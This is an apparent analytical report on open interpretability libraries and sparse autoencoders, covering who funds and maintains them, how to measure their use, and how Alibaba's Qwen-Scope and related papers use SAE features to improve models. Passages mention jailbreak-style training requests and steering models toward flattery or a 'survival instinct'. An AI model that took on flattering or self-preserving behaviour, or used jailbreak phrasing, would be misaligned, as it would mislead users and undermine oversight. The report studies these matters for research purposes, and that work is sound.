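The TransformerLens repository dates from August 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms' *TransformerLensOrg/TransformerLens*. After Nanda, Bryce Meyer maintained the library and designed version 3.0. When Meyer needed to step back, Larson took over as main maintainer in February 2026. Larson had spent ten years developing business software and heard about the library from Meyer, whom he knew from an earlier job. He had been contributing for only a few months when he took over.

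In the announcement of version 3.0, Larson thanks many contributors but mentions no employer or funder. The project has evidently sought donations, since Meyer described the new loading system on a page called "TransformerLens bridge funding" on Manifund, a website where people raise money for charitable projects.

nnsight and NDIF have a public funder. David Bau's group at Northeastern University in Boston develops both. In May 2024, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced a grant of $9 million for the work, with Bau as lead investigator, as reported in Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to 'democratize' artificial intelligence* (2024). The money comes in instalments. HigherGov's *National Deep Inference Fabric for Very Large Language Models*, a record of the award, shows that NSF first committed $1.6 million and had raised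 this to $6.2 million by August 2025, about 69 per cent of the announced sum. The award runs until 30 April 2028.

It covers the computing service, the nnsight library and a training programme, which Northeastern runs with a network of 63 universities and colleges. NDIF's processors belong to Delta, another NSF project. NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* lists one machine with eight H200 processors and six machines with four A40s each, or 32 processors in total.

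Joseph Bloom started SAELens, which was first released as a package in about April 2024. An early version names him and Chanin as maintainers. By February 2026, SourcePulse's *SAELens by decoderesearch* also listed Tigges and Anthony Duong. The code now belongs to Decode Research, which also runs Neuronpedia. The donation page, Neuronpedia's *Decode*, collects money for both projects through Ashgro Inc, which receives gifts on their behalf. The page lists Chanin as a donor.

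Google DeepMind's Language Model Interpretability Team built Gemma Scope. The company built the Gemma models, trained the SAEs and paid for both. It describes Gemma Scope 2 as the largest open release of interpretability tools by any AI laboratory. It could stop funding such releases at any time. Google has a commercial interest in better models, so it has reason to want the results whatever the team's motives.

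### What the makers say the tools are for

The makers of SAELens and Gemma Scope both give safety as a purpose of their tools. The SAELens developers list training and analysing SAEs as aims, followed by producing insights that make it easier to create safe and aligned AI systems. They argue on their donation page that raising the probability of a good outcome from AI by even 0.01 per cent would be worth many lives in expectation. Google DeepMind addresses the second release of Gemma Scope to "the AI safety community" and hopes it will lead to protections against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), invented facts and flattery.

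Google DeepMind's announcement of Gemma Scope 2 covers more than safety. To explain why tools for large models matter, the company gives the example of a 27-billion-parameter model that helped researchers find a possible route to a new cancer therapy. It presents this as the kind of ability that appears only in large models and that researchers might explain with such tools. Gemma Scope 2 was not trained on that particular model.

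NDIF's makers mainly cite open science as their purpose. They want academics to be able to study models that only companies can afford to run. NSF expects benefits for medicine, neuroscience, linguistics, the social sciences and the humanities as well as computing. The grant's public description mentions safety as one item in a list that also includes the models' capabilities, limitations, robustness and effects on society.

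*Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) puts research on large open models first because that goal can be achieved soonest. Bau wants the same standards to support safety audits later, including audits of closed models whose owners keep the weights. The purposes of NDIF and SAELens therefore differ mainly in their order.

But Bau also wants small application developers to have the same technical means of customising models as their larger competitors, and he expects the companies that own closed models to benefit from more productive developers. Under the definitions used here, that is a capabilities aim.

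The makers of TransformerLens say the least about what their tool is for. Its repository describes it simply as a library for mechanistic interpretability. Larson says he wants to close the gap between the models the library supports and the models people want to study, but he doesn't say why people want to study them.

People who download the code can use it for purposes other than the stated one. TransformerLens, SAELens and nnsight all have the MIT licence, which lets people use, change and sell software for any purpose as long as they keep the copyright notice. Gemma Scope's makers hadn't forbidden using it to reduce language mixing, as the Alibaba researchers did.

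### What the usage figures measure

Download counts are the easiest figures to find. People usually install these libraries from PyPI, the main public index of Python packages, and outside services publish weekly totals. The totals below for the three libraries come from DepScope, which rates the health of software packages. Stars are bookmarks that GitHub users can give a project.

| Library | Downloads in one week | GitHub stars |
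|---|---|---|
| TransformerLens | 19,775 (April 2026) | 954 (May 2024) |
| SAELens | 18,241 (to 1 May 2026) | about 1,000 (November 2025) |
| nnsight | 6,807 (March 2026) | 951 (August 2026) |

The download figures come from DepScope's *transformer_lens* and its entries for SAELens and nnsight. The star counts come from Ecosyste.ms for TransformerLens, Decode Research's GitHub page for SAELens, and Good First Issue's *ndif-team repositories* for nnsight. NDIF's GitHub page showed 891 stars for nnsight in April 2026, so it gained about 60 in four months. The three libraries' star counts aren't comparable, because the TransformerLens count is more than two years older than the nnsight count.

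The growth in downloads is clearer. Between June 2024 and spring 2026, monthly downloads rose roughly 30-fold for SAELens, from 2,577 to about 79,000, and roughly tenfold for nnsight, from 2,970 to about 29,000. The 2026 numbers are monthly equivalents of the weekly figures.

These increases are in downloads, not people. A researcher who rents a fresh machine for every experiment downloads the library each time, and so does an automatic test that runs whenever a programmer changes the code. A university that keeps its own copy may account for one download and fifty users. *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, in the Python Packaging User Guide, warns that caches, mirrors and scripts make the totals inaccurate, and that a high total is a poor guide to a package's quality.

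The totals for TransformerLens and SAELens also overlap. SAELens requires TransformerLens, so installing SAELens on a fresh machine downloads both. If every SAELens download in the table had also triggered a TransformerLens download, only about 1,500 of the weekly TransformerLens downloads would have been made separately. The true number is probably higher, because the two figures cover different weeks and many machines will already have had a copy. But the table can't show that TransformerLens has more users of its own than nnsight.

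GitHub stars measure attention. Giving one takes little effort, people rarely take them back, and a star from 2023 counts as much as one from last week. Star counts also miss indirect use. For example, researchers at Meta used TransformerLens to build an interactive display of how language models process text. SourcePulse's *llm-transparency-tool by facebookresearch* lists 1,237 stars for the display, but starring or using it doesn't add to the star count for TransformerLens. The display is also a clear example of a large AI company building on the library.

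Citations are a closer measure of research use, but they include papers that only mention a tool and leave out those whose authors used it without citing it. NDIF asks authors to cite the nnsight paper and to email the team when they publish, which helps only if authors remember to do so.

NDIF also keeps a public catalogue of papers. It reported 32 papers on its page about citing the project in April 2026, and more than 110 on its home page by June. New research alone probably doesn't explain the increase. More likely, NDIF changed which papers it counts, since its team has been working on a program that automatically finds papers "citing or using" its tools. Under that description, a paper that names nnsight once in a list of related software could count as much as one that depends on NDIF for every experiment.

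The best measure of use is whether a paper's authors ran the code. Many authors publish their programs, and a search for lines that import `transformer_lens`, `sae_lens` or `nnsight` finds most of the direct users among them. For Gemma Scope, one can search for its file names. Google DeepMind says the first Gemma Scope set made possible studies of invented facts, secrets stored in a model and safer training. A code search misses papers without published code, and a leftover import line doesn't prove that a result depended on the library.

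None of these measures captures use inside companies well. Counts based on papers tend to understate use for capabilities work, because companies have more reason to publish a safety study than to explain how they improved a product.

### How to sort the papers by aim

To find out how much of the tools' use is for safety and how much is for capabilities, someone has to read the papers. NDIF's catalogue is a good place to start because two readers could get through its 110 papers in a few weeks. For the other tools, the readers could combine citations with a code search, remove duplicates and draw a random sample, with a fixed number of papers for each tool and year so that recent papers and popular tools don't dominate the sample.

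The readers would first set aside papers whose authors cite the tool but did not run it. They would then use the abstract and introduction of each remaining paper to judge separately whether the authors state a safety aim and whether they state a capabilities aim.

Asking two yes-or-no questions about each paper works better than choosing one label, because a mixed paper doesn't have to be assigned to one side. The answers give four groups.

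| | Capabilities aim | No capabilities aim |
|---|---|---|
| Safety aim | Both: *Qwen-Scope*, with tools for auditing and for improving models | Safety: a study of how to detect secrets that a model knows |
| No safety aim | Capabilities: Deng and colleagues on language mixing | Neither: a study of how models process sentences |

The hardest cases will be papers that mention safety in only one sentence. Many interpretability papers open by saying that understanding models could make them safer, then study something such as how a model adds numbers. A lenient rule would count the opening remark as a safety aim, while a strict rule would require at least one experiment on harmful behaviour. The fairest solution is to sort the papers under both rules and publish both results. If the share of papers counted as safety research falls from 60 per cent under the lenient rule to 20 per cent under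 the strict one, that difference is more informative than either figure.

The readers should also record what each paper measured. A paper with a safety aim may report only that a model's test scores improved, and anyone worried about spillovers would want to know how often this happens.

Two people should sort every paper independently, because a single reader's habits could decide the outcome. Simple agreement can look impressive by accident, so researchers usually correct it with Cohen's kappa:

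κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of papers the readers agree on, and p_e is the share they would agree on by chance. Suppose each reader finds a safety aim in 40 of 100 papers, and they agree on 80 papers. By chance they would both say yes on 0.4 × 0.4 of the papers and both say no on 0.6 × 0.6, so p_e is 0.52. Kappa is then 0.28/0.48, or 0.58, which is only moderate agreement. The readers would need to make their rules more precise before trusting the totals.

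Sample size matters most for the smallest group. If 15 of 100 randomly chosen papers have a capabilities aim, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so the true share is plausibly between 8 and 22 per cent. With 400 papers, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. Reading the whole NDIF catalogue would remove the sampling error, but only for the catalogue, which leaves out many users.

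In their survey of model sizes, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues did not sort papers by aim, but someone could reread the same papers to do so. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach and colleagues (2024) studied how interpretability has influenced natural language processing, the wider field that deals with text. They analysed citations around papers from two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023 and surveyed people in the field. Interpretability papers were well cited outside their own area, and many new methods built on their findings. But the most influential papers on other subjects tended to cite those findings without being driven by them.

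That result is a reason not to treat citations as influence. It also covers a period before SAELens and Gemma Scope existed and concerns spillovers through ideas in published findings, so it doesn't measure how often people use the code or the trained SAEs to improve a model.

### Neuroscientists, students and other users

Some users are neither safety nor capabilities researchers. *NDIF*, the Northeastern team's poster for a 2026 European neuroscience conference, presents artificial networks as stand-ins for brains. Neuroscientists can't record or control all the activity of a living brain in fine detail, but a researcher using nnsight can read and change any activation in an artificial network. The team compares these changes to lesion studies, which examine what a brain can no longer do after damage, and to optogenetics, which uses light to switch cells on and off.

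The poster lists completed research with NDIF on how models represent the same concept in several languages, how they track what other people believe, and how they process sentences. These are questions about minds and language, and researchers who study them may not state any aim of making models safer or more capable. Because the poster is also an invitation to collaborate, it is better evidence that NDIF wants neuroscientists as users than that many already use it.

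Students are another audience. NDIF's training programme offers course materials and workshops, and its Workbench website lets people run experiments without programming. A class of thirty may use the same large model in an afternoon and never publish anything. NDIF's chat server had more than 1,200 members by June 2026, many times the number of papers in its catalogue. Some members will be students or curious programmers, and others will be researchers who haven't published yet.

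The "neither" group could be the largest in a sample of papers, because many researchers only want to know how models work. It would then be less accurate to describe a tool's users as divided between safety and capabilities researchers, though both would still have access to the "neither" group's findings.

### Depending on one or two maintainers

A maintainer answers questions, reviews other people's changes, fixes bugs and releases new versions. If nobody does this work, the library still runs, but it gradually stops working with new models and updates to other software.

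TransformerLens survived its latest change of maintainer, but the succession depended heavily on an acquaintance from a previous job. When version 3.0 came out, Larson still had a backlog of proposed changes to review and was inviting users to book calls with him about bugs. This is generous, and it also shows how much the project depends on one person's time.

Users also depend on the maintainer's plans. Larson intends to remove the old HookedTransformer in the next major version, and may also remove the layer that lets scripts use the old hook names. A 2023 script that works today could then break. Its author can keep an old version of the library, but that version won't support new architectures. SAELens users faced a similar choice when version 6 reorganised the training code.

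SAELens installs TransformerLens, so a fault in TransformerLens can spread to SAELens. SAELens looks healthy by most signs, with 22 proposed changes in one month in early 2026. It has four named maintainers, but DepScope counts only one on the package index, PyPI, which lists the library under Chanin's account. If he became unavailable, the others could still change the code on GitHub, but they might have trouble publishing a new release under the same name.

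The MIT licence offers some protection, since anyone may copy an abandoned library and continue developing it. By May 2024, people had made 216 copies of TransformerLens on GitHub. Most such copies are made to try out or propose a change, though, and keeping one up to date takes the same skilled labour that the original lacked. Neglect of the shared tools would probably hurt independent researchers, including those working on safety, more than company teams, because a large company can assign an engineer to maintain a copy and a doctoral student usually can't.

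NDIF depends less on one person because it has a university team and a large grant. But a hosted service needs money every month. If NSF doesn't renew the award in 2028 and nobody else funds the service, nnsight will still work on users' own machines, but researchers who rely on NDIF for models with hundreds of billions of weights will lose their access.

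## Using interpretability tools to improve a model

Companies rarely publish how they improve their products, so outsiders seldom learn whether interpretability helped. Alibaba is an exception. In April 2026, Alibaba Cloud announced a set of SAEs for the company's Qwen models. The accompanying paper, *Qwen-Scope*, describes how Alibaba's researchers use the SAEs' features to steer models, compare benchmarks, prepare training data and correct faults during training.

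The set covers seven models from the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 series, with between 1.7 and 35 billion parameters. Two are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Each model has two groups of SAEs, and each group has one residual-stream SAE per layer, for a total of 14 groups and 544 SAEs. All are TopK SAEs with an L0 of 50 or 100. According to Alibaba Cloud, the team trained them on 0.5 billion tokens. That is an eighth of the smallest amount that Lieberum and colleagues used for Gemma Scope. Almost no features were dead at the end of training.

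### Steering

The team steers a model by adding a feature's direction to its residual stream:

h′ = h + αd

Here h is the residual stream at one layer for one token, d is the feature's direction, and α is a number the researcher chooses. The researcher repeats the addition for every token the model generates. A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. If a feature has a strength of 6 on some token, an α of −6 removes its contribution, while an α of −10 pushes the model into a state the feature never produces in normal use.

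To find the right features, researchers compare texts that have the property they want to control with texts that don't, and pick the features whose average strength differs most between the two sets. They can also search labels that a language model has written for the features.

The paper illustrates steering with two examples. In the first, a Qwen3 model answering an English prompt switched to Chinese partway through. The team ranked the features by their strength on that answer, found a very active one for Chinese and suppressed it. The model then answered entirely in English. In the second, the team strengthened a feature for classical Chinese while the model was continuing a modern story, and the model switched to a classical literary style.

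These are single cases, with no success rate and no comparison with prompting. In the second case, a developer could simply ask the model to write in classical Chinese, and prompting outperformed SAE steering on AxBench. The first case is more useful as a diagnosis, because developers can use it to choose which feature to target in training. The team warns against relying on steering alone, because it doesn't permanently improve the model and may harm its performance on unrelated tasks.

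### Measuring overlap between benchmarks

Developers test each new version of a model on many benchmarks, and many of the questions test the same thing. *Qwen-Scope* cites two maths problems, one about the percentage of blue spools of thread and one about the percentage of red socks. If such questions are interchangeable, developers could rank their models with a small sample of them. Checking this directly requires running many models on the full benchmark, so *Qwen-Scope* looks for an estimate that needs only one model.

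They run this model on every question and record which SAE features are active at the last token. They then calculate c(n), the average share of the benchmark's features that a random sample of n questions activates. For a benchmark with N questions and F different features, the redundancy score is

(c(1) + c(2) + … + c(N)) / F

Suppose a benchmark has three questions. Two activate features 1, 2 and 3, and the third activates features 1, 2 and 4. On average, one question covers 75 per cent of the four features and two cover about 92 per cent, while all three cover 100 per cent. These proportions add up to 2.67, and dividing by the four features gives a score of 0.67. If each question instead activated three features that the others didn't, the proportions would add up to 2 and there would be nine features, so the score would be 2/9, or 0.22.

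To check the score, the team evaluated 26 pre-training checkpoints on 17 benchmarks and measured how well random samples of the questions reproduced the ranking from the full benchmark. The feature score had a rank correlation of 0.85 with this direct measure.

Part of that correlation may come from the size of the benchmarks. In a very large benchmark, even a small fraction of the questions can be enough to rank the models and activate most of the features, so both measures tend to rise with size. Two cases don't fit this explanation. GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, has 1,319 questions and is more redundant than MMLU-Redux, which has 3,000, while SuperGPQA has 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy. But the team doesn't report how well size alone would have predicted the result, or compare the features with a measure that takes less compute, such as the similarity of the questions'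 wording.

The same features can show how much one benchmark covers another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63 per cent of GSM8K's features, but GSM8K activates only 10 per cent of MATH's. MATH therefore activates about six times as many features as GSM8K.

Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, this kind of overlap had a correlation of 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores. Models trained for longer improve on nearly everything, which makes even unrelated benchmarks look similar, so the team used MMLU scores to control for general ability. The correlation then rose to 0.76. They conclude that developers who already use MATH can safely drop GSM8K. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a correlation of this size, since 37 per cent of GSM8K's features don't appear in MATH, and some of them may matter for a particular product.

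### Recognising toxic text

Developers often filter toxic text out of their training data, usually with a separately trained classifier. Alibaba's team tested whether SAE features could replace that classifier. For each of 13 languages, they took 4,000 texts, half toxic and half clean, and counted how often each feature was active in each half. They kept the features whose counts differed most. The filter classifies a text as toxic if any of these features is active anywhere in it.

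Suppose a feature is active in 80 per cent of toxic texts and 5 per cent of clean ones. A filter using only that feature would have an F1 score of 0.86 on a balanced test. Adding features to the filter catches more toxic texts but also causes more false alarms, and the team found little benefit beyond the first few.

On 1,000 further English texts, the filter had an F1 score of more than 0.90 with both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. Marking every text as toxic would score 0.67 on this test. The filter's scores are slightly inflated because they come from the layer that did best on the test texts. However, choosing the layer beforehand, by the size of its strongest feature's difference, usually picked the same layer or one almost as good.

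The team emphasises that the filter needs few labelled examples. It kept about 99 per cent of its performance with a tenth of the labelled texts. Features chosen using English texts also worked well for Russian and French, but much less well for Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

The important missing comparison is with a linear probe, which can also learn from a small number of examples and doesn't require an SAE. The SAE filter has the advantage that a developer can see which feature flagged a text, and at which word.

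### Writing safety data and the fifteenfold claim

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests by showing them examples, which may not cover rare kinds of harmful request. Alibaba's team used SAE features to find such gaps in Qwen3-8B's training data and fill them.

They began with examples from WildJailbreak, a public collection of harmful and harmless requests, some phrased to get around a model's safeguards. They ran these through an SAE for layer 30 and noted which features never activated. They used a language model to pick out the safety-relevant features from their descriptions. For each missing feature, GPT-4 wrote a direct request and then disguised versions, while another model, mainly GPT-3.5, wrote suitable answers. The team kept an example only if it activated the intended feature. The finished set covered 99.74 per cent of the target features.

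The team then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 general examples plus different sets of safety examples. All results are percentages.

| Safety examples | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0 | 34.5 | 71.75 |
| 40,000 real | 16.5 | 43.0 | 70.25 |
| 120,000 real | 21.0 | 21.5 | 78.75 |
| 200,000 real | 24.0 | 19.0 | 78.50 |
| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic without target features | 20.0 | 36.0 | 72.00 |
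| 4,000 real, 4,000 synthetic for missing features | 24.0 | 20.5 | 77.75 |

Alibaba Cloud claims that this method makes training data about 15 times more efficient. The paper doesn't use that figure, but it matches the result that a mixed set of 8,000 examples reached almost the same accuracy as 120,000 real safety examples. The claim therefore applies to one kind of safety data for one model. Every run also used 50,000 general examples, so the total fell from 170,000 to 58,000, or by about a factor of three.

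It is also hard to state a general rate of exchange because accuracy fell when the team increased the number of real examples from 8,000 to 40,000, rose at 120,000, and stayed about the same at 200,000. The model trained on 120,000 real examples was also better at mathematics, scoring 82.6 per cent on GSM8K against 77.0 per cent for the model trained on the mixed set.

Accuracy in this test is 100 minus the average of the two error rates, so it can rise without the model refusing more harmful requests. Compared with 8,000 real examples, the mixed set raised accuracy by reducing unnecessary refusals by 14 percentage points, while the success rate of harmful requests rose by 2. Every rate is a multiple of half a point, which suggests that the team tested 200 requests of each kind. The increase in successful harmful requests could easily be chance, but the drop in unnecessary refusals is probably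 real, and it makes the model more useful. The test provides no evidence that the method improves protection against harmful requests.

The comparison with other synthetic data is the strongest part of the experiment. Both mixed sets are the same size and have the same share of real examples, so the 5.75-point gain in accuracy probably comes from targeting missing features. The team got similar results when they repeated the procedure using Gemini 3 Flash to write both the requests and the answers.

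### Finding gaps in other kinds of training data

Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, had already used the approach for four tasks. They identified the task-relevant features that a large collection of text for each task activated, then measured what share of them a smaller data set also activated. For each missing feature, a language model first wrote a few candidate examples. The researchers then showed the model one that activated the feature strongly and one that activated it weakly, and asked for more examples. This produced better coverage than giving the model only a description of the feature.

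They compared their data with data from seven other synthesis methods, using the same number of examples for each. Most experiments used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but the instruction-following test used the base version of Llama 3 8B.

| Task | Examples | Starting score | Best rival | SAE-guided data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests | 200 | 39.0 | 58.8 | 62.6 |
| Predicting which answer people prefer | 300 | 62.9 | 72.8 | 76.2 |
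| Steering flattery | 3 | 16.7 | 21.3 | 40.7 |
| Steering survival instinct | 3 | −2.0 | 23.3 | 40.0 |
| Following instructions | 2,000 | 1.8 | 11.1 | 21.3 |

The tasks use different scales. The toxicity score is the area under a curve that relates missed cases to false alarms, and random guessing would score about 7. The steering score is the difference in test accuracy between adding a direction and subtracting it. The instruction-following score is how often GPT-4-Turbo judges the model's answer better than its own.

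The SAE-guided data has a large lead in following instructions, but its lead in detecting toxicity is smaller than the variation between runs, which was about 4 points for both that data and the best alternative. Drawing a general conclusion from the steering results would be risky because they rest on three synthetic examples and some of the alternatives' scores varied by more than 20 points.

Li and colleagues also report that their 2,000 instruction examples achieve a win rate similar to that of the 300,000 in MAGPIE, another synthetic set. They took MAGPIE's score from its own paper, so the two win rates come from separate experiments. When they tested 2,000 examples from each method themselves, MAGPIE's win rate was only 6.7 per cent.

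To test whether the SAE was necessary, they clustered the model's raw activations and wrote examples for the clusters that the data covered poorly. The toxicity score rose only to 45.6, compared with 50.6 for randomly chosen SAE features and 62.6 for missing ones. This suggests that the SAE helps, but SynAlign, which scored 58.8 in the main comparison, doesn't use an SAE either. It spreads examples out according to the distances between their embeddings, vectors that represent whole texts. A better method based on ordinary vectors might therefore come close to the SAE on this task.

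The method depends on a language model to decide which features are relevant. Two graduate students checked its choices for three of the tasks and agreed with 84 to 86 per cent of them. When the researchers deliberately gave 20 per cent of the features the wrong description, the toxicity score fell to 58.9, about the same as the best competing method's.

The approach seems less useful for reasoning. In preliminary tests on GSM8K and LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the gains were smaller than on the main tasks. The researchers suspect that reasoning depends on calculations spread over several layers, which an SAE for one layer can't capture.

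### Fine-tuning against language mixing

Deng and colleagues' treatment for language mixing, which *Qwen-Scope* includes among its uses, adds a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning:

loss = ordinary loss + λ · Σ max(0, f − a)

Here f is the value of a feature for the unwanted language before the SAE sets small values to zero, and a is the feature's usual value in text of the language being written. The sum covers the chosen features, and λ controls the strength of the penalty. The penalty starts at a instead of zero because a can be negative. If it started at zero, such a feature could rise well above its usual value before the penalty took effect.

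They compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning alone, fine-tuning plus GRPO (a common form of reinforcement learning), and fine-tuning plus a penalty that the paper doesn't describe. The table gives the percentage of answers with stray Chinese or Korean after training on the larger of two data sets.

| Method | 1.7B, Chinese | 1.7B, Korean | 8B, Chinese | 8B, Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.96 | 0.43 |
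| With GRPO | 0.66 | 0.34 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| With the other penalty | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| With the SAE penalty | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.66 | 0.07 |

The SAE penalty worked much better than the alternatives for Chinese in the small model and for Korean in the large one. For Chinese in the large model, the three methods performed almost equally, so a developer would have had little reason to train an SAE for that fault alone. GRPO did slightly better than the SAE penalty in one case, with stray Russian in 0.06 per cent of answers against 0.07 per cent, although the paper describes the penalty as consistently better than the baselines.

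The other methods in the comparison also had side effects. Qwen3-8B lost 2.1 points on MMLU with the SAE penalty, 1.3 with GRPO and 1.4 with the other penalty. On HellaSwag, the loss was 2.9 points with the SAE penalty and 8 with the other penalty.

### Reinforcement learning against endless repetition

Language models occasionally repeat the same passage until they reach their length limit. To find features connected with this, Alibaba's team collected such answers and compared each repeated token's first occurrence with its last. Because the token is the same at both points, a difference is less likely to come from the token itself. Some features were close to zero before the loop began and stayed high after it started. Strengthening them made normal answers repetitive, and suppressing them reduced repetition in answers that were prone to it.

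The same features were active when the model repeated a user's question on request or copied out the options of a multiple-choice question. Penalising the features in training, as the team did for language mixing, could have damaged this useful repetition. The team therefore used them in reinforcement learning, where the reward applies to the whole answer.

In DAPO, the type of reinforcement learning they used, the model writes a group of answers to each question and receives a reward for each. Training makes answers with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. Endless repetition rarely appears in a group, so ordinary training does little to discourage it. The team steered the model towards repetition while it wrote one answer in each group, which gave it a bad example to learn from.

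They had first tried the opposite, steering the model towards better answers. This failed because steering could not make the model solve problems that need several precise steps, and it made the text less fluent. Poor fluency does less harm in a bad example, since the model learns to avoid such text.

The team tested the method on Qwen3 models with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters and measured repetition on about 10,000 other prompts. With the method, repetition fell quickly to a very low level in all three models, while ordinary DAPO reduced it only modestly. Scores on MGSM, a set of maths problems in several languages, rose by 2.3 to 5.8 points, compared with changes of −0.3 to +1.1 points under ordinary DAPO. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, all three models lost 0.7 to 2.1 points.

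The gains in mathematics may have little to do with repetition. DAPO scales each reward as follows:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

If all eight answers in a group are correct and earn a reward of 1, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. If one of the eight is a steered failure with a reward of 0, the correct answers each get an advantage of about 0.38 and the failure gets −2.65, so adding the failure also reinforces the correct answers. DAPO normally avoids groups with identical rewards through a step called dynamic sampling, but the team switched this off in both versions to save time. Comparing the method with DAPO with dynamic sampling on would show how much of the gain comes from more varied groups.

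A simpler way to create the bad example is to repeat one of the model's sentences many times, without using an SAE. Such a text might differ from the loops the model produces on its own, so it could be less effective. The team compared their method only with ordinary DAPO, so their results are good evidence that repetitive examples help, but not that an SAE is needed to produce them.

### Induction heads, H3 and Hyena

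Potts had argued before Alibaba's release that interpretability was already improving models. One of his main examples was the discovery of induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic described in 2021 and 2022. They found that transformers develop these heads during a short phase early in training, when the models also become much better at using earlier parts of a text.

Attention takes a lot of computation for long texts because it compares every token with every earlier one. Doubling the length roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. State-space models avoid this by compressing the earlier text into a summary of fixed size, but in 2022 they were still worse than transformers at modelling language.

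Researchers at Stanford and their collaborators used the Anthropic finding to work out why. They gave state-space models artificial tasks that an induction head can solve. In one, the model reads pairs such as "a 2, c 4, b 3" and must answer 2 when it sees "a" again. The existing models did badly. The group then designed H3, published in December 2022. One component of H3 remembers recent tokens, and multiplications let the model compare them with later ones. H3 solved the tasks, and a version that kept two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size.

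A group including some of the same researchers published Hyena in February 2023. It replaces attention with long convolutions, which combine tokens according to their distance from each other, and with gates that depend on the text. The researchers again used recall tasks to choose between designs. On texts of about 2,000 tokens, Hyena performed as well as transformers while using roughly 20 per cent less computation in training.

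Neither design replaced the transformer. Researchers at Stanford later found that most of the remaining gap between such models and transformers came from recalling information given earlier in the text, the ability these tasks were meant to test. This led to BASED, which combines a form of attention that needs less compute with ordinary attention over a short window. Mamba, a more successful state-space model from December 2023, uses a simplified version of H3's basic block. Several newer language models, including Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, combine layers that need less compute with some full attention. Models based on Hyena, such as the Evo models, have had more success with DNA, which has very long sequences.

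The H3 and Hyena papers credit Anthropic's work on induction heads, so that work had some influence, but it is uncertain how much. Computer scientists had been testing neural networks on recalling pairs since at least 2014, and someone could have found the weakness of state-space models with those tests alone. Anthropic's finding gave designers a good reason to think that an artificial recall task mattered for ordinary language.

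### Attention sinks and Potts's argument

Potts also cites research on attention sinks, tokens that receive a large share of a model's attention although they carry little information. The first token of the text is an attention sink in most language models. A token's attention weights over itself and earlier tokens must add up to 1, so the weight still has to go somewhere when none of those tokens is relevant to an attention head. The first token is a suitable place because every later token can attend to it.

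This explained why models failed when developers tried to save memory in long conversations by keeping only the most recent tokens. The output collapsed as soon as the first tokens were dropped. In 2023, researchers at MIT, Meta and other institutions showed that keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones prevents the collapse without any retraining. The model can then continue for millions of tokens, though it can't recall the text that was removed.

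Other designers have built a sink into the model. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, each attention head has a learned number b that enters the calculation of the weights:

weight of token i = exp(s_i) / (exp(b) + Σ exp(s_j))

Here s_i is the head's score for token i. If four tokens all have a score of 0, ordinary attention gives each a weight of 0.25. With b = 3, each gets about 0.04, so all four contribute little to the head's output.

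In a related discovery, researchers found that vision transformers were storing information about the whole image in unimportant background patches. They improved the models by adding extra tokens, called registers, to hold this information instead. The phenomenon also affects SAE training. Alibaba's team found extremely large activations in two of the Qwen3 models, especially at the first token, and left them out of the training so they would not dominate the reconstruction error.

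Researchers found attention sinks by looking at which tokens received attention, which takes little more than printing the attention weights. The first remedy was very simple, and none of this work required an SAE. Potts counts such informal studies as interpretability, and under his definition, all major innovations in AI come from extensive analysis of how networks learn and behave. He gives positional encodings as another example. Researchers studied how transformers represent word order, found the limits of early methods and developed better ones that helped make very long inputs possible.

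Under such a broad definition, interpretability is almost bound to have improved models, since engineers usually examine a fault before they fix it. Potts's examples are good evidence that understanding a model can help improve it, but weak evidence for the value of the specialised tools. He says that informal analysis differs from the structured kind most prominent in the field, and he wants researchers to look for methods with a clear path from analysis to improvement.

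### What developers took from others

| Improvement | Route | What the developers reused |
|---|---|---|
| H3 and Hyena | Ideas | The finding about induction heads |
| Keeping or building in attention sinks | Ideas | Published observations of attention |
| Less language mixing in Gemma and Llama models | Artifacts and ideas | Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and a published subtraction technique |
| Less language mixing and repetition in Qwen models | Ideas | Published methods for training SAEs and steering |
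| Training data in *Less is Enough* | Ideas | Published SAE methods, plus open-source code for fine-tuning |

Neither *Qwen-Scope* nor the paper by Li and colleagues reports using the main shared interpretability libraries. *Qwen-Scope* doesn't mention TransformerLens, nnsight or SAELens. The only interpretability library it cites is dictionary_learning, as the source of the method for filtering out extremely large activations. Li and colleagues trained their own SAE, and the open-source programs they name in their training details are for fine-tuning, reward models and steering. Researchers don't always cite the software they use, so early experiments may still have relied on these libraries.

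The libraries might also not appear because a company that trains language models needs them less. A TopK SAE takes only a few lines of code to run, and such a company already has software for collecting activations at scale. The libraries save more work for someone who studies many models or has never written a hook.

With the SAEs Alibaba has released, a small company that fine-tunes a Qwen model can look for gaps in its own data without training an SAE itself, although it still has to work out what the features mean.

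An SAE fits only one model, but developers can use it to write training data that also improves other models. Li and colleagues used an SAE for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to find missing features, had that model write training examples, and trained three models on them to detect toxic requests. Scores rose from 39.0 to 49.1 for Llama, from 27.7 to 47.2 for Mistral-7B-Instruct and from 51.4 to 68.2 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct. Qwen2 learned more from data based on Llama's features than from data based on its own.

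## Checking whether results obtained with the tools add up

Two groups can use the same library for years without either learning anything from the other. Four tests can show whether a line of research is cumulative, meaning that later results build on earlier ones:

- **Reuse:** other researchers need the result for work of their own.
- **Reproduction:** other people repeat the study and get the same result.
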